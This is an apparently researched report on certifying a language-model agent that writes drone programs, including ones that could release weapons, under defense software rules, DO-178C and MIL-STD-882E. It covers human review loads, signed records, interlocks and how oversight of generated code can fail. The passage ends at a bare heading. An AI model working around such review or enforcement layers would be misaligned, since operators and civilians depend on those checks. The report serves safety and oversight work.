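Section 3.6 also requires performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, which the team must verify before deployment and monitor during operation. The drone agent is such a capability, so these duties apply to the agent as a whole even if nobody has to review its individual programs. The evidence rule also still applies under the narrow reading, because it is in section 3.5 and doesn't depend on AI having written the code. To avoid that rule, a unit would have to argue that the program isn't software, which is difficult under the department's definition.

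The best objection to the strict reading is that it covers far too much, including database queries and spreadsheet formulas. It's hard to believe the department wants a component list for every query an analyst types. Under the strict reading, units might also have to share each drone program in a repository for reuse, because the instruction requires that of custom-developed code, with exemptions for some national security work. The instruction must have some unstated limit, and the natural one is to ask for evidence about the system that runs the queries rather than about each query. But an analyst who writes a query knows what it is meant to do and can take responsibility for it. No person wrote the drone program with that knowledge, which is a reason to be stricter with it.

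The clearest points in the instruction are that the program is software and that the agent needs benchmarks and monitoring. The instruction does not settle whether a person must read each program, and it does not mention code that a system writes and discards during use. It holds the "developer" fully accountable but does not identify who that is when an operator types a request. The operator may be unable to read Python, and the engineers who built the agent never saw the program.

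The department does not appear to have published a clarification. One could come from the chief information officer, whose office sets the evidence formats, or from the under secretary for research and engineering, who is responsible for guidance on putting AI into software.

### The cost of reading every program

Suppose a headquarters makes 500 requests a day, and a reviewer takes ten minutes to read each program, compare it with the request and record a decision. Full change control would also require testing. The reviews alone would take about 83 hours a day, so the headquarters would need 11 reviewers every day of the week, each working an eight-hour shift without breaks. Even if requests arrived evenly around the clock, one would come in about every three minutes, so at least four reviewers would have to be on duty at all times. In busy periods requests would queue, and a drone that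 could have left within seconds would wait well over ten minutes.

A smaller unit with forty requests a day might manage, because ten-minute reviews would take less than seven hours, which one person could fit into a shift. The delay would then matter more than the labor. A request to watch a bridge for an hour can usually wait ten minutes, but a moving vehicle may be gone by then.

At one minute each, 500 reviews take a little over eight hours, but faster reviews catch less. A minute is probably enough to spot the wrong recipient, but not to work out that `nearest` ignores the detour around the no-fly box. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, guidance from a department website for software teams, warns that when reviewers cannot keep pace, the human in the loop provides "compliance theater, not assurance". It advises teams to track how much review they do relative to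 the AI's output.

A rejection rate can also show whether reviewers are paying attention. In GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, an official reports that teams reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production. Kevin Walsh of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, says he likes this metric because accepting everything would mean "some ugly code". The 70% figure probably doesn't apply to short programs built from approved tools, which may be right far more often. A low rejection rate for drone programs could therefore mean that the generator is good or that the reviewers have stopped reading. The unit could find out which by adding faulty programs to the review queue, with the tools disconnected, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

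### Approving the request, a plan or a class of programs

A unit could try to save time by having people approve something other than the code. The easiest choice is the request, which adds no work because the operator has already typed it and presumably wants it carried out. But approving the request leaves the generator's output unexamined. Someone approving either of the two bridge requests would not have learned which drone would fly or when the images would arrive. It is hard to call this a review of "unverified input", because the approver never sees that input.

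An operator can learn more from a plan in plain language. Before takeoff, the operator might read, "Send drone 4 around the north side of the box, watch the bridge for 60 minutes, then send all images to the intelligence cell." If reading and approving each plan takes twenty seconds, 500 plans take less than three hours a day, split among operators who are already at their screens. Code.mil recommends a similar process when several agents develop software, in which a person reviews the coordinating agent's plan before work starts and approves the outcome afterwards. For a drone flight, approving the outcome would come too late to prevent harm.

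A plan is only useful if it matches the program. A language model asked to summarize the code might describe what the operator wanted rather than what the code does. Fixed software could translate each tool call into a standard sentence, which is feasible with only eight tools. Details such as the drone's number become available only after the program has made its first few calls, so the system would have to pause before `fly` and fill them in. Omissions are easy to overlook even in an accurate plan. The example omits what the drone will do after the hour, and a busy operator may not think to ask.

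A unit could also approve a whole class of programs in advance, such as "one drone watches one place for up to two hours and sends images to the intelligence cell". Software would then check that each new program belongs to the class. Similarly, Army Cyber Command's task force decides for each task whether an AI agent may do it alone or a person still has to check the work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

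Class approval takes one careful review instead of hundreds of hurried ones, but the reviewer never sees the program that runs. Both bridge programs fit the class above, although they can choose different aircraft. A tighter definition would remove that difference, and the tightest would be a template in which the generator fills in only the place and the duration. A person could review every line of such a template, so it is the most likely to satisfy the rule on human approval, but it would lose most of the flexibility that made a generator attractive. Broader classes would need stronger evidence, perhaps a machine proof that every program in the class stays within set limits. The instruction doesn't specify whether such a proof could replace a human reader.

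Older guidance for developers is more cautious. Code.mil ranks AI autonomy from level 0, where the AI only gives advice, to level 5, where it deploys code on its own. The drone agent comes closest to level 3, where an agent may run commands in a constrained environment once the team has defined how to undo them. The interpreter is a constrained environment, but nobody can undo a flight or recall images that someone has seen. For anything above the department's low-sensitivity Impact Level 2, the guidance recommends starting at levels 0 and 1, where a person carries out every action. Code.mil's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, marked as a draft, advises against using generative AI to write executable logic for safety-critical, mission-critical or weapons software. Both documents address software development, and the second leaves autonomous agents for later guidance,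 so neither determines what an agent may do in operation.

### What an automatic record can supply

The system can meet several of the demands by keeping a record of every run. An invented record for the bridge program might look like this:

```
request:    "Move the nearest free drone over the bridge..."
operator:   17, at 09:42:10
program:    full text, fingerprint a41c...
generator:  model 3.2, standing instructions 14
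limits:     interpreter 2.0, tool policies 31, zone data of 09:30
check:      passed, approved tools only
calls:      fly(drone 4, route 88), allowed at 09:42:16 ...
signature:  9be0...
```

The signature is a number that the system computes from the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this system made the record and that nobody has altered it since. If each record also contains the previous record's fingerprint, an investigator can tell when a record is missing from the middle of the series.

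| Demand | What the record supplies | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Versions of the interpreter, tools and policies | Very little, if the program can use nothing else |
| Build integrity | Proof that the text the generator wrote is the text that ran | Whether someone had tampered with the generator |
| Security | The result of the admission check | Tests of this particular program |
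| Models and datasets | The exact model version | Training data, which a supplier may not disclose |
| Monitoring in operation | Tool calls to compare with the benchmarks | Whether the operator got what they wanted |
| Human approval | Who approved the program, and when | Whether that person understood it |

The system should sign the first part of the record before the program starts and add the tool calls as they happen. If the interpreter crashed during a flight, investigators would then still have the program and the versions behind it. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain* describes policy software that can require logging before execution.

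The record should include the generator's standing instructions, even though the department no longer seems to ask for them. Code.mil describes a draft, numbered 8430.AA, that would have required an "AI bill of materials" listing the models, training data and behavioral definitions used in software development. For the drone agent, the behavioral definitions are the standing instructions. The published instruction doesn't use the term "AI bill of materials", and its list of what to record leaves out behavioral definitions.

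The Army had sought comments on an AI bill of materials in 2023, according to C4ISRNET's *US Army seeks industry input on AI bill of materials* (2023), but later settled for a "baseball card" of key facts, as Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a policy paper that CyberScoop covered in June 2026, argues that AI bills of materials need more groundwork before organizations can adopt them widely. A common format has started to emerge, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA developed with other G7 governments, according to TechInformed's *CISA G7 partners outline minimum AI SBOM elements*.

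The stored records also need protection, because the Department of War treats custom code with a military application as controlled technical information as soon as it exists, and because a month of drone requests would show an adversary what commanders were looking for. A unit that wants to rely on signed records and class approvals, instead of having a person read each program, can apply for an exception to the instruction and propose this as its alternative approach.

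## Airborne software under DO-178C

A drone agent with a valid ATO and a signed record of every program still needs approval from whoever decides whether the aircraft is safe to fly. For software, that decision is often based on DO-178C, a standard that sets objectives for planning, writing, checking and recording airborne software. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same text as ED-12C.

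How much of the standard applies to the drone agent depends on where the interpreter runs. In the bridge example, it runs at a command post, and only a route reaches the aircraft. The drone's flight software can treat that route as input, much as an airliner's flight computer treats a flight plan a pilot enters. If the unit moves the interpreter onto the drone so that it keeps working when the radio link fails, the generated program becomes airborne software, and someone has to show how it meets the standard or why it doesn't have to.

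### When military aircraft have to meet it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves civil aircraft in the United States. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes DO-178C as one acceptable way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules. Manufacturers may propose another method, but those that choose DO-178C must follow it in all applicable respects.

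The circular covers aircraft that hold a civil type certificate. The US armed services approve the airworthiness of their own aircraft, so the circular doesn't bind them directly. There appears to be no general rule that every military aircraft must meet DO-178C, but a service or a contract can require it. The standard also matters for military aircraft that go through civil certification, such as the KC-46 tanker, which Boeing developed from an airliner. In other cases, meeting the standard is one way to persuade the service's airworthiness officials to approve the aircraft. Those officials may also count a drone's ground control station as part of the aircraft system, in which case the standard could matter for the command post too.

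### Levels, traceability and coverage

Engineers first determine the worst effect a software failure could have. That effect sets the software's level, which determines how many DO-178C objectives apply.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash that kills many people | 71 | Every statement and decision, plus MC/DC |
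| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor, such as a change of flight plan | 26 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set amount |

For traceability, engineers break each high-level requirement into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and link those in both directions to the source code and to tests. At Level A, they must also look for instructions the compiler added that don't correspond to anything in the source code, and verify any they find.

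Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. The measure with the odd name, MC/DC, stands for modified condition/decision coverage. It is easiest to see on one line of code, invented here, from a drone's takeoff check:

```
if link_ok and (route_clear or waiver): take_off()
```

A single test in which the drone takes off covers every statement. Covering the decision takes another test in which it stays on the ground. MC/DC demands evidence that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself, and four tests can supply it:

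| Test | `link_ok` | `route_clear` | `waiver` | Takes off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `link_ok`, tests 1 and 3 only in `route_clear`, and tests 3 and 4 only in `waiver`. The outcome changes in each pair. If the programmer had typed `and` where the line has `or`, test 1 would catch the mistake, because the drone would stay on the ground. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, would miss it, although they cover the decision.

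*DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), a guide to the revised standard, explains that only tests based on requirements count toward structural coverage, so engineers may not write tests simply to reach more code. If the requirements-based tests never reach a line of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there. The standard requires teams to remove such "extraneous" code, with a narrow exception for code that never gets into the executable program.

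Configuration control ties all this evidence to one version of the software. For software loaded into equipment already on the aircraft, the FAA wants the part number to be verifiable after loading and protection against corrupted or partial copies. It also wants safeguards against accidentally enabling the loading function in flight. An interpreter aboard a drone would routinely receive new programs during flights.

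### The objectives that a late program misses

A system that writes its code after approval can still meet some DO-178C objectives, because software can check them in a second or two. Other objectives depend on work that has to be done beforehand.

| Objective | Normal evidence | Evidence for a program written on request |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements are accurate and consistent | Engineers review them before coding | The operator's sentence is the requirement, and words like "nearest" are ambiguous |
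| Code traces to low-level requirements | Links that a reviewer has checked | Nobody wrote any low-level requirements |
| Code follows a coding standard | A report from a code checker | The same kind of report, produced automatically |
| The executable program meets its requirements | Results of tests based on the requirements | Nobody has written tests for this request |
| The tests cover the code | A coverage measurement | There are no tests to measure |
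| The approved configuration is complete | A review of the final product against its records | The review ended before the program existed |

The coding standard is the easiest to apply. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) tested code from ChatGPT, Gemini and three other assistants with a commercial checker that looks for violations of MISRA C++, a set of rules for safer programs. Every drone program could be checked the same way before it runs, and the standard would need few rules because only eight tools are permitted. Passing the check would not show that a program sends the right aircraft.

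At Level D, nobody would have to review the text of a drone program. Pothon notes that DO-178C dropped the demand for evidence of low-level requirements and source code at this level, largely so that manufacturers could use commercial products whose suppliers don't disclose them. The program's behavior would still need tests against high-level requirements, and Pothon stresses that all the configuration management objectives still apply. The agent could meet part of these requirements by rehearsing each program against simulated tools, which would catch a program that never finishes or that flies into the no-fly box. Rehearsal couldn't show that the operator meant the rail bridge, because nobody has recorded that as the expected result.

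DO-178C and its companion documents have provisions for content that arrives late, and a team could try applying four of them to the drone agent.

### Parameter data

Airborne programs often read configuration tables or databases from separate files. DO-178C calls this content a parameter data item and allows a manufacturer to change the file without verifying the whole program again. Manufacturers sometimes fill in such files after certification, while building or maintaining an individual aircraft.

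According to Pothon, the permission has several conditions. High-level requirements must define the structure of the file, the attributes of its elements and, where applicable, their values. Engineers must show that the program handles every value the requirements allow and withstands a file with an invalid structure. They must then verify the file itself, checking that each value is correct as well as within range. RTCA's *FTP 1034 Rev 3* (2024), an informational paper on these objectives, adds that the file may contain only elements that the high-level requirements define.

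The no-fly box and the list of approved recipients fit this description well. Treating them as parameter data would also close a gap in the ordinary software baseline, because Pothon says the rules for identifying and managing executable code apply to parameter files too. But someone, or a trusted tool, would have to verify the coordinates every time the box moves.

A request template fits DO-178C nearly as well. If the generator can fill in only a place and a duration, engineers can test the fixed program over the whole range of both. They would still need a way to confirm that the place is correct, perhaps by showing it to the operator on a map.

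A whole generated program is harder to treat as data because the order of its calls matters. A team could define its structure with a grammar, and the first bridge program, which has no loops or conditions, resembles a table of settings. But with eight tools and eight calls there are about 16.8 million possible sequences, even before counting the choice of coordinates. The interpreter would reject most of these as nonsense, but showing that the fixed software "handles every value" would still mean showing that it copes with any program the grammar allows. If the grammar includes loops and conditions, that means verifying a programming language rather than a table.

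### User-modifiable software

The standard also has a category for software that the aircraft's operator may change. An airline might, for example, change the format of the reports its aircraft send to headquarters. The manufacturer and the authority agree on the limits of such changes before the first certification. Pothon says changes within those limits then need no further review by the authority. A program-writing agent would need a very similar arrangement.

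The permission works only if the software has a protected part, which contains everything that matters for safety, and a modifiable part that cannot interfere with it. Pothon says teams must develop the protection mechanisms to the same level as the protected software and qualify any tool those mechanisms involve. If the drone carried an interpreter, the protected part would include the interpreter, the tools and the policy checks, and generated programs would go in the modifiable part.

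Under the FAA's circular, the modifiable part also has a software level, and whoever develops it must meet at least that level. If a bad drone program could cause a Level C failure, each program needs Level C evidence, including low-level requirements and tests that reach every statement. A generator can't produce that evidence in seconds, so the team has to bring the program's own level down to E, or at worst D, by making the protected part strong enough that no program can endanger anyone.

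That is more demanding than blocking the no-fly box. The protected software would have to reject a route into a hillside, keep the drone away from other aircraft, and refuse an hour of observation if the battery couldn't also power the flight home. It would have to keep working when a program calls `fly` a thousand times in a minute. It would also need its own procedure for when a program stops halfway, since neither bridge program specifies what the drone should do after the hour. A team would need all of these protections to justify the low level.

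With all of them in place, the argument is good and doesn't depend on the quality of the language model. But it leaves out a lot, because watching the wrong bridge may not affect the safety of flight. Harm that results from using the images to choose a target falls under MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety, which applies to defense systems in general, including aircraft.

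This category may not have been meant for changes that no person makes. An airline that edits a report format has staff who know about the change and can test it. The drone's user types a sentence, and the generator makes the modification. The agreed limits could cover that, but an authority would be entitled to ask who is responsible for each change.

### Whether an interpreted program is data or code

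DO-332, the supplement on object-oriented programming and related techniques, seems to rule out treating the generated program as just a file that a certified interpreter reads. A team might argue for this on the grounds that the processor only ever runs the interpreter.

Wanja Zaeske of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing an interpreter for aircraft that runs WebAssembly, a compact program format also used by web browsers. In *WASM Interpreter for Safety*, Zaeske writes that DO-332 allows the format an interpreter directly executes to be treated as object code, the form of a program that a processor runs. Aviation authorities expect a large share of the evidence to be about object code. In an earlier presentation, *WebAssembly in Avionics* (2023), Zaeske considers whether such a program might be a parameter data item, and answers that interpreter input "shall be treated like"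 executable object code. That presentation credits the rule to DO-297, a document on shared computers in aircraft, rather than to DO-332. Under both accounts, interpreted "data" that works as a program needs the same evidence as a program.

Zaeske's reason for this rule is almost the opposite of the one behind the drone agent. He wants engineers to certify a program once, in its WebAssembly form, and keep that evidence when an airline replaces the computer it runs on, which works because the program stays the same. He calls generating object code at run time "prohibitive" under the assumptions of DO-178C. He is referring to compilers that translate a program while it runs, but an agent that writes a new program for each request departs further from those assumptions.

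The rule also affects how engineers should build the interpreter. Many interpreters translate a program into a private internal format and run that. Zaeske points out that the evidence would then have to cover the internal format, so his interpreter executes the original program directly. Ordinary Python has the same problem because it converts program text to bytecode before running it. An airborne version of CaMeL's restricted Python would do better to skip that step, so that the text that passed the admission check is the text that runs.

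A suitable interpreter could be hard to find. *On the Design of a WebAssembly Interpreter for Safety Critical Avionics Applications* (Zaeske, Önem and colleagues, 2025) reports that dozens of WebAssembly interpreters exist, but that none was designed for safety-critical avionics and that they break various assumptions in DO-178C and DO-332. WebAssembly does have features that an enforcement layer needs. It keeps a program inside its own memory, and an interpreter can count instructions to stop a program that runs too long.

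DO-332 therefore closes a loophole without creating a new route to certification. The user-modifiable category remains available because it is explicitly for software. A team that wants to use that category should classify the drone program as code and argue that the protections around it are adequate.

### Qualifying the generator as a tool

Conventional code generators already write a good deal of aircraft software. In *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025), engineers modeled the system as connected blocks in Simulink, tested the model, and used a generator, Embedded Coder, to translate it into C code. They then ran the code through separate analysis and testing software and documented how it traced to the design, so they didn't have to trust the generator.

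A team can skip some of that checking if it qualifies the generator. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) states that a tool needs qualification when an organization relies on its output without full manual verification. DO-330 sets out how to qualify a tool. The aim is for the tool to provide at least as much confidence as the work it replaces, according to a sentence of DO-178C quoted in part in LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification*.

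The effort needed to qualify a tool depends on the damage it could do if it were faulty. Pothon describes three criteria that, together with the software level, determine the tool qualification level, from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5. The FAA's circular includes the combinations.

| What a faulty tool could do | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an error into the airborne software (criterion 1) | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
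| Miss an error, where the team also uses its result to drop other checks (criterion 2) | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error in the item it checks (criterion 3) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator meets criterion 1. To qualify one, its developers write requirements for the translation of each kind of block. An addition block becomes an addition in C, for example, and a switch block becomes an `if` statement. Because the kinds of block and the ways to connect them are limited, the developers can build each translation to its requirement, test it, and exclude combinations they haven't verified. The evidence applies to code that the tool has not yet written, as long as the model uses only the approved blocks. An aircraft team with a qualified generator can skip reviews that compare the generated code with the model, but it still has to get the model right and test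 the finished software.

Conventional code generators also write code nobody has seen before, so that alone doesn't disqualify a language model. But a conventional generator's developers can explain, rule by rule, why their tests cover the next input model. For a language model, parts of that explanation are missing. There is no complete list of the kinds of sentence an operator might type, and often no single correct program to compare the output with. According to Pothon, even TQL-4, the fourth of the five levels, requires a description of all the tool's functionality and detail about its architecture. Nobody can yet write that description for a model's weights. People in this field are cautious. Zaeske's team, for example, avoids macros, small pieces of code that expand into more code, because an authority might want each one qualified as a criterion 1 tool.

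*Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) expects code generation by language models to need the strictest kind of qualification, with the long and expensive process repeated for each new version. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a team may reuse a qualification without further work only if the tool's version, level, records, operating environment and requirements are all identical. After a change to the tool, an impact analysis determines which parts of the old evidence remain valid, and the applicant bears the burden of proof. Requalification is already a burden for conventional software. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool that searches programs for errors by mathematical analysis, warns that each release with new capabilities may need requalification.

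Determinism alone does not settle whether a tool can be qualified. DO-178B, the edition before DO-178C, let teams qualify only deterministic tools, those that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. Pothon's account of the rewritten criteria and the FAA's circular don't mention that condition, and it is unclear whether DO-330 keeps it in some form. In practice, a tool whose output varies would be very hard to qualify, because a passed test would be weak evidence about the next run. The repeatable installation that Thinking Machines built would meet the old definition, but there would still be no argument that its tests cover the next operator's request.

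A more basic problem with this route is that DO-330 covers tools that engineers use while they develop or verify software. They finish using the tool and test its output before submitting the result for approval. The drone agent's generator runs after approval, during operations, so it looks more like part of the aircraft system than a tool. An authority could then ask for evidence about the generator itself, at the level that the severity of its failures requires.

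Tool qualification is more useful for the tools that check the generator's output. Pothon mentions teams that leave a code generator unqualified and verify its output with other tools. A checker that can miss errors but not introduce them needs TQL-4 or TQL-5, and it has a short list of rules that engineers can test. A checker used in service is part of the system, so it raises the same objection as the generator, but it is conventional software of the kind DO-178C was written for.

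### Standards for machine learning

If the generator is part of the aircraft system, the relevant standard would be one for machine learning. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been preparing one together under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, says the standard is needed because existing ones assume that people design software for other people to read and that code traces to requirements, and a trained model breaks both assumptions. The same reasoning applies to the drone agent.

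The first issue is deliberately narrow. The August 2025 draft covers models that learn by supervised training, from examples with known answers, and stop learning before they enter service. It goes no higher than Level C and leaves out information security and human factors. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026 but had about 1,800 comments from its first ballot to work through, and it isn't clear whether it met that date. A second issue is to cover reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group's page, gives June 2027 as the target for a report on that subject.

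A language model probably falls outside the first issue even if its owner freezes it, because most of its training consists of predicting the next word in huge collections of text, which is only loosely supervised, and developers commonly add reinforcement learning afterwards. A frozen model that recognizes runways in camera images gives answers in a fixed form, such as a position, so engineers can measure how often they are close enough. But a program generator, even when frozen, still writes programs that nobody has seen. The committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, and it is hard to say what the threshold would measure for a generated program.

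The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), a concept paper followed in June 2026 that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and "Level 3" systems, the agency's most autonomous class. EASA is now moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation. A manufacturer can't yet certify a program-writing agent against the concept paper, because it isn't a means of compliance.

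The FAA is also still developing its guidance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes both agencies as adapting existing safety standards and emphasizing model validation, transparency and continuous monitoring. It says developers will have to establish a model's limits and show how it behaves with rare weather, failed equipment and incomplete sensor data. Developers of a program generator would also have to show how it handles unusual requests.

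### Planning a mission and flying the aircraft

For a mission-level planner such as the drone agent, the simplest course is to keep the generator and interpreter on the ground and send the aircraft only a route. The airborne software, certified in the normal way, checks that route as it would check one from a human planner. If the interpreter must be on board, the rules for user-modifiable software suit it best, with the no-fly boxes and other limits stored as parameter data. Both arrangements depend on protected software that keeps the aircraft safe whatever the program requests. In either arrangement, the airworthiness case needs no evidence about the language model, although the people who rely on the images will want some.

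None of the four routes suits flight control, the software that moves the control surfaces and sets the engine power many times a second. A fault in this software can cause the loss of the aircraft almost at once, so on a crewed aircraft it is typically Level A. The modifiable part can't be lowered to Level E when its output keeps the aircraft in the air. Speed is another obstacle. Zaeske estimates that a purely interpreted program runs about 22 times slower than ordinary object code. The faster methods translate the program on the aircraft, and he finds the standards unclear on that. Engineers have flown untrusted control software under a monitor that can take over, as on the X-62A test aircraft, but that monitor must itself be able to fly the aircraft.

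A language model can still help write flight control software before approval. Engineers would treat its output as a draft, trace it to requirements and test it to Level A like any other flight control code.

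## Weapon and system safety under MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* covers mishaps, which are events that cause unintended death, injury, illness or damage. A contract can make the standard binding. It applies to the harm caused if a drone photographs the wrong bridge and an attack follows. It also applies if a weapon hits a passing civilian car, but not to the damage a weapon does to its intended target.

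Version E dates from May 2012, and the department issued changes to it on September 27, 2023. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) lists the changes, which added civilian harm to the text and updated some references but did not alter the software tables. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in a briefing titled *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a working group had found 62 gaps. They said the department would write version F only if that group recommended it and a standards council approved. The department doesn't appear to have published version F, and a commercial catalog lists the 2023 text, under the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as the most current. According to conference slides by Green, the standard contains no guidance on AI or machine learning, so a team has to apply rules for ordinary software.

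### From a hazard to a level of rigor

Engineers first list the hazards, such as "the drone releases a weapon at a place the operator did not choose". They then grade the worst credible result. The grades also cover environmental damage, which is left out here:

- Catastrophic: a death, a permanent total disability, or a loss of $10 million or more.
- Critical: a permanent partial disability, at least three people in the hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million.
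- Marginal: an injury that costs someone a day of work, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million.
- Negligible: anything less.

For hardware, engineers would next estimate how often the mishap will happen. The standard takes a different approach to software because the probability that a single software function fails is "difficult at best" to determine, and past failures of other software are no guide. Engineers instead ask how much control the software has, using five categories:

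1. Autonomous: the software controls hazardous hardware, and nothing can detect an error and step in before the mishap.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls such hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to step in.
3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command that a person or another controller must complete, and redundant, independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition the team has defined. Software that supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions also belongs here if it has similar backup.
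4. Influential: the software supplies information that helps an operator decide, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. No safety impact.

The severity and the category together give a software criticality index, from 1 (the strictest) to 5. The matrix in the standard is as follows:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
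| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each index has a required level of rigor, meaning a minimum set of analysis and test tasks. The last column shows the risk level that the team must record if it doesn't finish those tasks.

| Index | What the team must do | Risk level if unfinished |
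|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyze requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyze requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyze requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | Nothing more, once safety engineers have confirmed that the software has no safety role | None |

### A drone that only points a camera

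Suppose a crew flies the drone, and the generated program can only point its camera. (The tools in this example are again invented.) The worst damage the program can do directly is to break the camera mount, which is negligible if the repair costs less than $100,000. The strictest index in the negligible column is 4, which requires some safety testing but no analysis. If the unit only wants to count trucks, the software may qualify for category 5.

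The software criticality index changes if the intelligence cell uses the images to choose targets. The program does the same thing as before, but an image of the wrong bridge could lead to a death, so the severity is catastrophic. With several independent checks between the image and the attack, such as a second sensor and an analyst with a separate map, the software fits software control category 3 and gets an index of 2. Without those checks, it doesn't clearly fit any category. A cautious team would put it in category 2, which gives an index of 1.

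The same camera tool can have a software criticality index from 5 to 1, depending on what people do with the images. A unit could start by counting trucks and gradually move to selecting targets without any change to the software. The standard requires the program office to reconsider hazards when the users or the mission change, but someone has to notice the new use and report it.

### A drone that can release a weapon

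Suppose the program also has a tool called `release`, which drops a weapon on a target. A mistake could kill someone, so every design below is in the catastrophic column.

| Design | Category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The program releases the weapon, and nothing can stop it | 1 | 1 |
| An independent interlock has time to block the release | 2 | 1 |
| A person must complete the release, but there is no other independent protection | 2, on a cautious reading | 1 |
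| A person must complete the release, and independent mechanisms cover each defined hazard | 3 | 2 |
| The program has no `release` tool and only proposes targets, with several independent checks | 3 | 2 |

An interlock blocks an action until certain conditions hold. This one might keep the weapon locked unless the drone is inside an approved area and no friendly unit is within a set distance. It could prevent most of the terrible outcomes, but the index remains 1 because the first two categories have the same index for catastrophic hazards.

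A human release decision doesn't lower the index by itself, because Category 3 also requires redundant sources of safety information. If the operator sees only the coordinates and picture that the program supplied, the operator may confirm the program's mistake. For a real check, the unit would need a source that the program can't influence, such as another aircraft's camera.

Even with all of this, the index only reaches 2. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) state this as a general limit in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper. They say category 3 is the safest a function can reach if it controls hazardous hardware or supplies safety-critical information and its failure could be catastrophic. This is probably because category 4, for influential software, covers only "safety-related"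 information, a term that the standard elsewhere reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps. The matrix still includes an index of 3 for category 4 in the catastrophic column.

Reducing the severity has a larger effect. If the drone carried a smoke marker that could at worst cause a minor injury, the index would be 3 with an interlock and 4 with a human decision and the redundant protections.

The standard also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. Eliminating the hazard by design comes first, followed by changing the design to make the mishap less likely or less severe, adding engineered features such as interlocks, and providing warnings. Procedures and training come last, and teams should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. A rule that operators must approve each release is close to a procedure. A switch that keeps the weapon electrically locked until the operator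 closes it is an engineered feature, so it ranks higher, even though the same person makes the same decision.

### The analysis that nobody can do in advance

An index of 1 requires safety analysis of the code. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), which turns the standard into 13 tasks, lists this analysis as the ninth. Analysts pick the functions and modules to examine, decide what to look for, and analyze the software that needs the highest rigor. They can do this for the `release` tool and the interlock, but not for the program that calls `release`, because that program doesn't exist until the operator types the request.

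At an index of 2, the code analysis is no longer required. This saves some work for conventional software, but for the drone agent it removes the one task that is plainly impossible. So although a human decision and redundant protections can change the index by only one step, that step matters more here than it first appears.

The remaining tasks are still difficult. A team can analyze the agent's overall architecture, but it can't analyze the design of a program that hasn't been written, and the program's detailed requirements arrive only with the request. The team could define the function more broadly, as "turn an operator's request into a release command", and analyze and test that. This is a reasonable reading of the standard, which assigns categories to functions, but the tests would cover only a sample of the programs the function can produce.

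The joint guide lets a project tailor the rigor tasks if both the buyer and the developer approve. The team could propose an automatic admission check that analyzes each program just before it runs. This would be a good check for known hazards, such as a call to `release` inside a loop, but it can't replace a human analyst's search for hazards that nobody has listed.

The enforcement layer needs full rigor in any case. The standard treats software that guards against a catastrophic hazard as safety-critical itself, so a team should expect a software criticality index of 1 for the last barrier before a weapon release. Because the standard defines software to include data, the approved area and the positions of friendly units also belong in the safety analysis.

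### Who may accept the missing evidence

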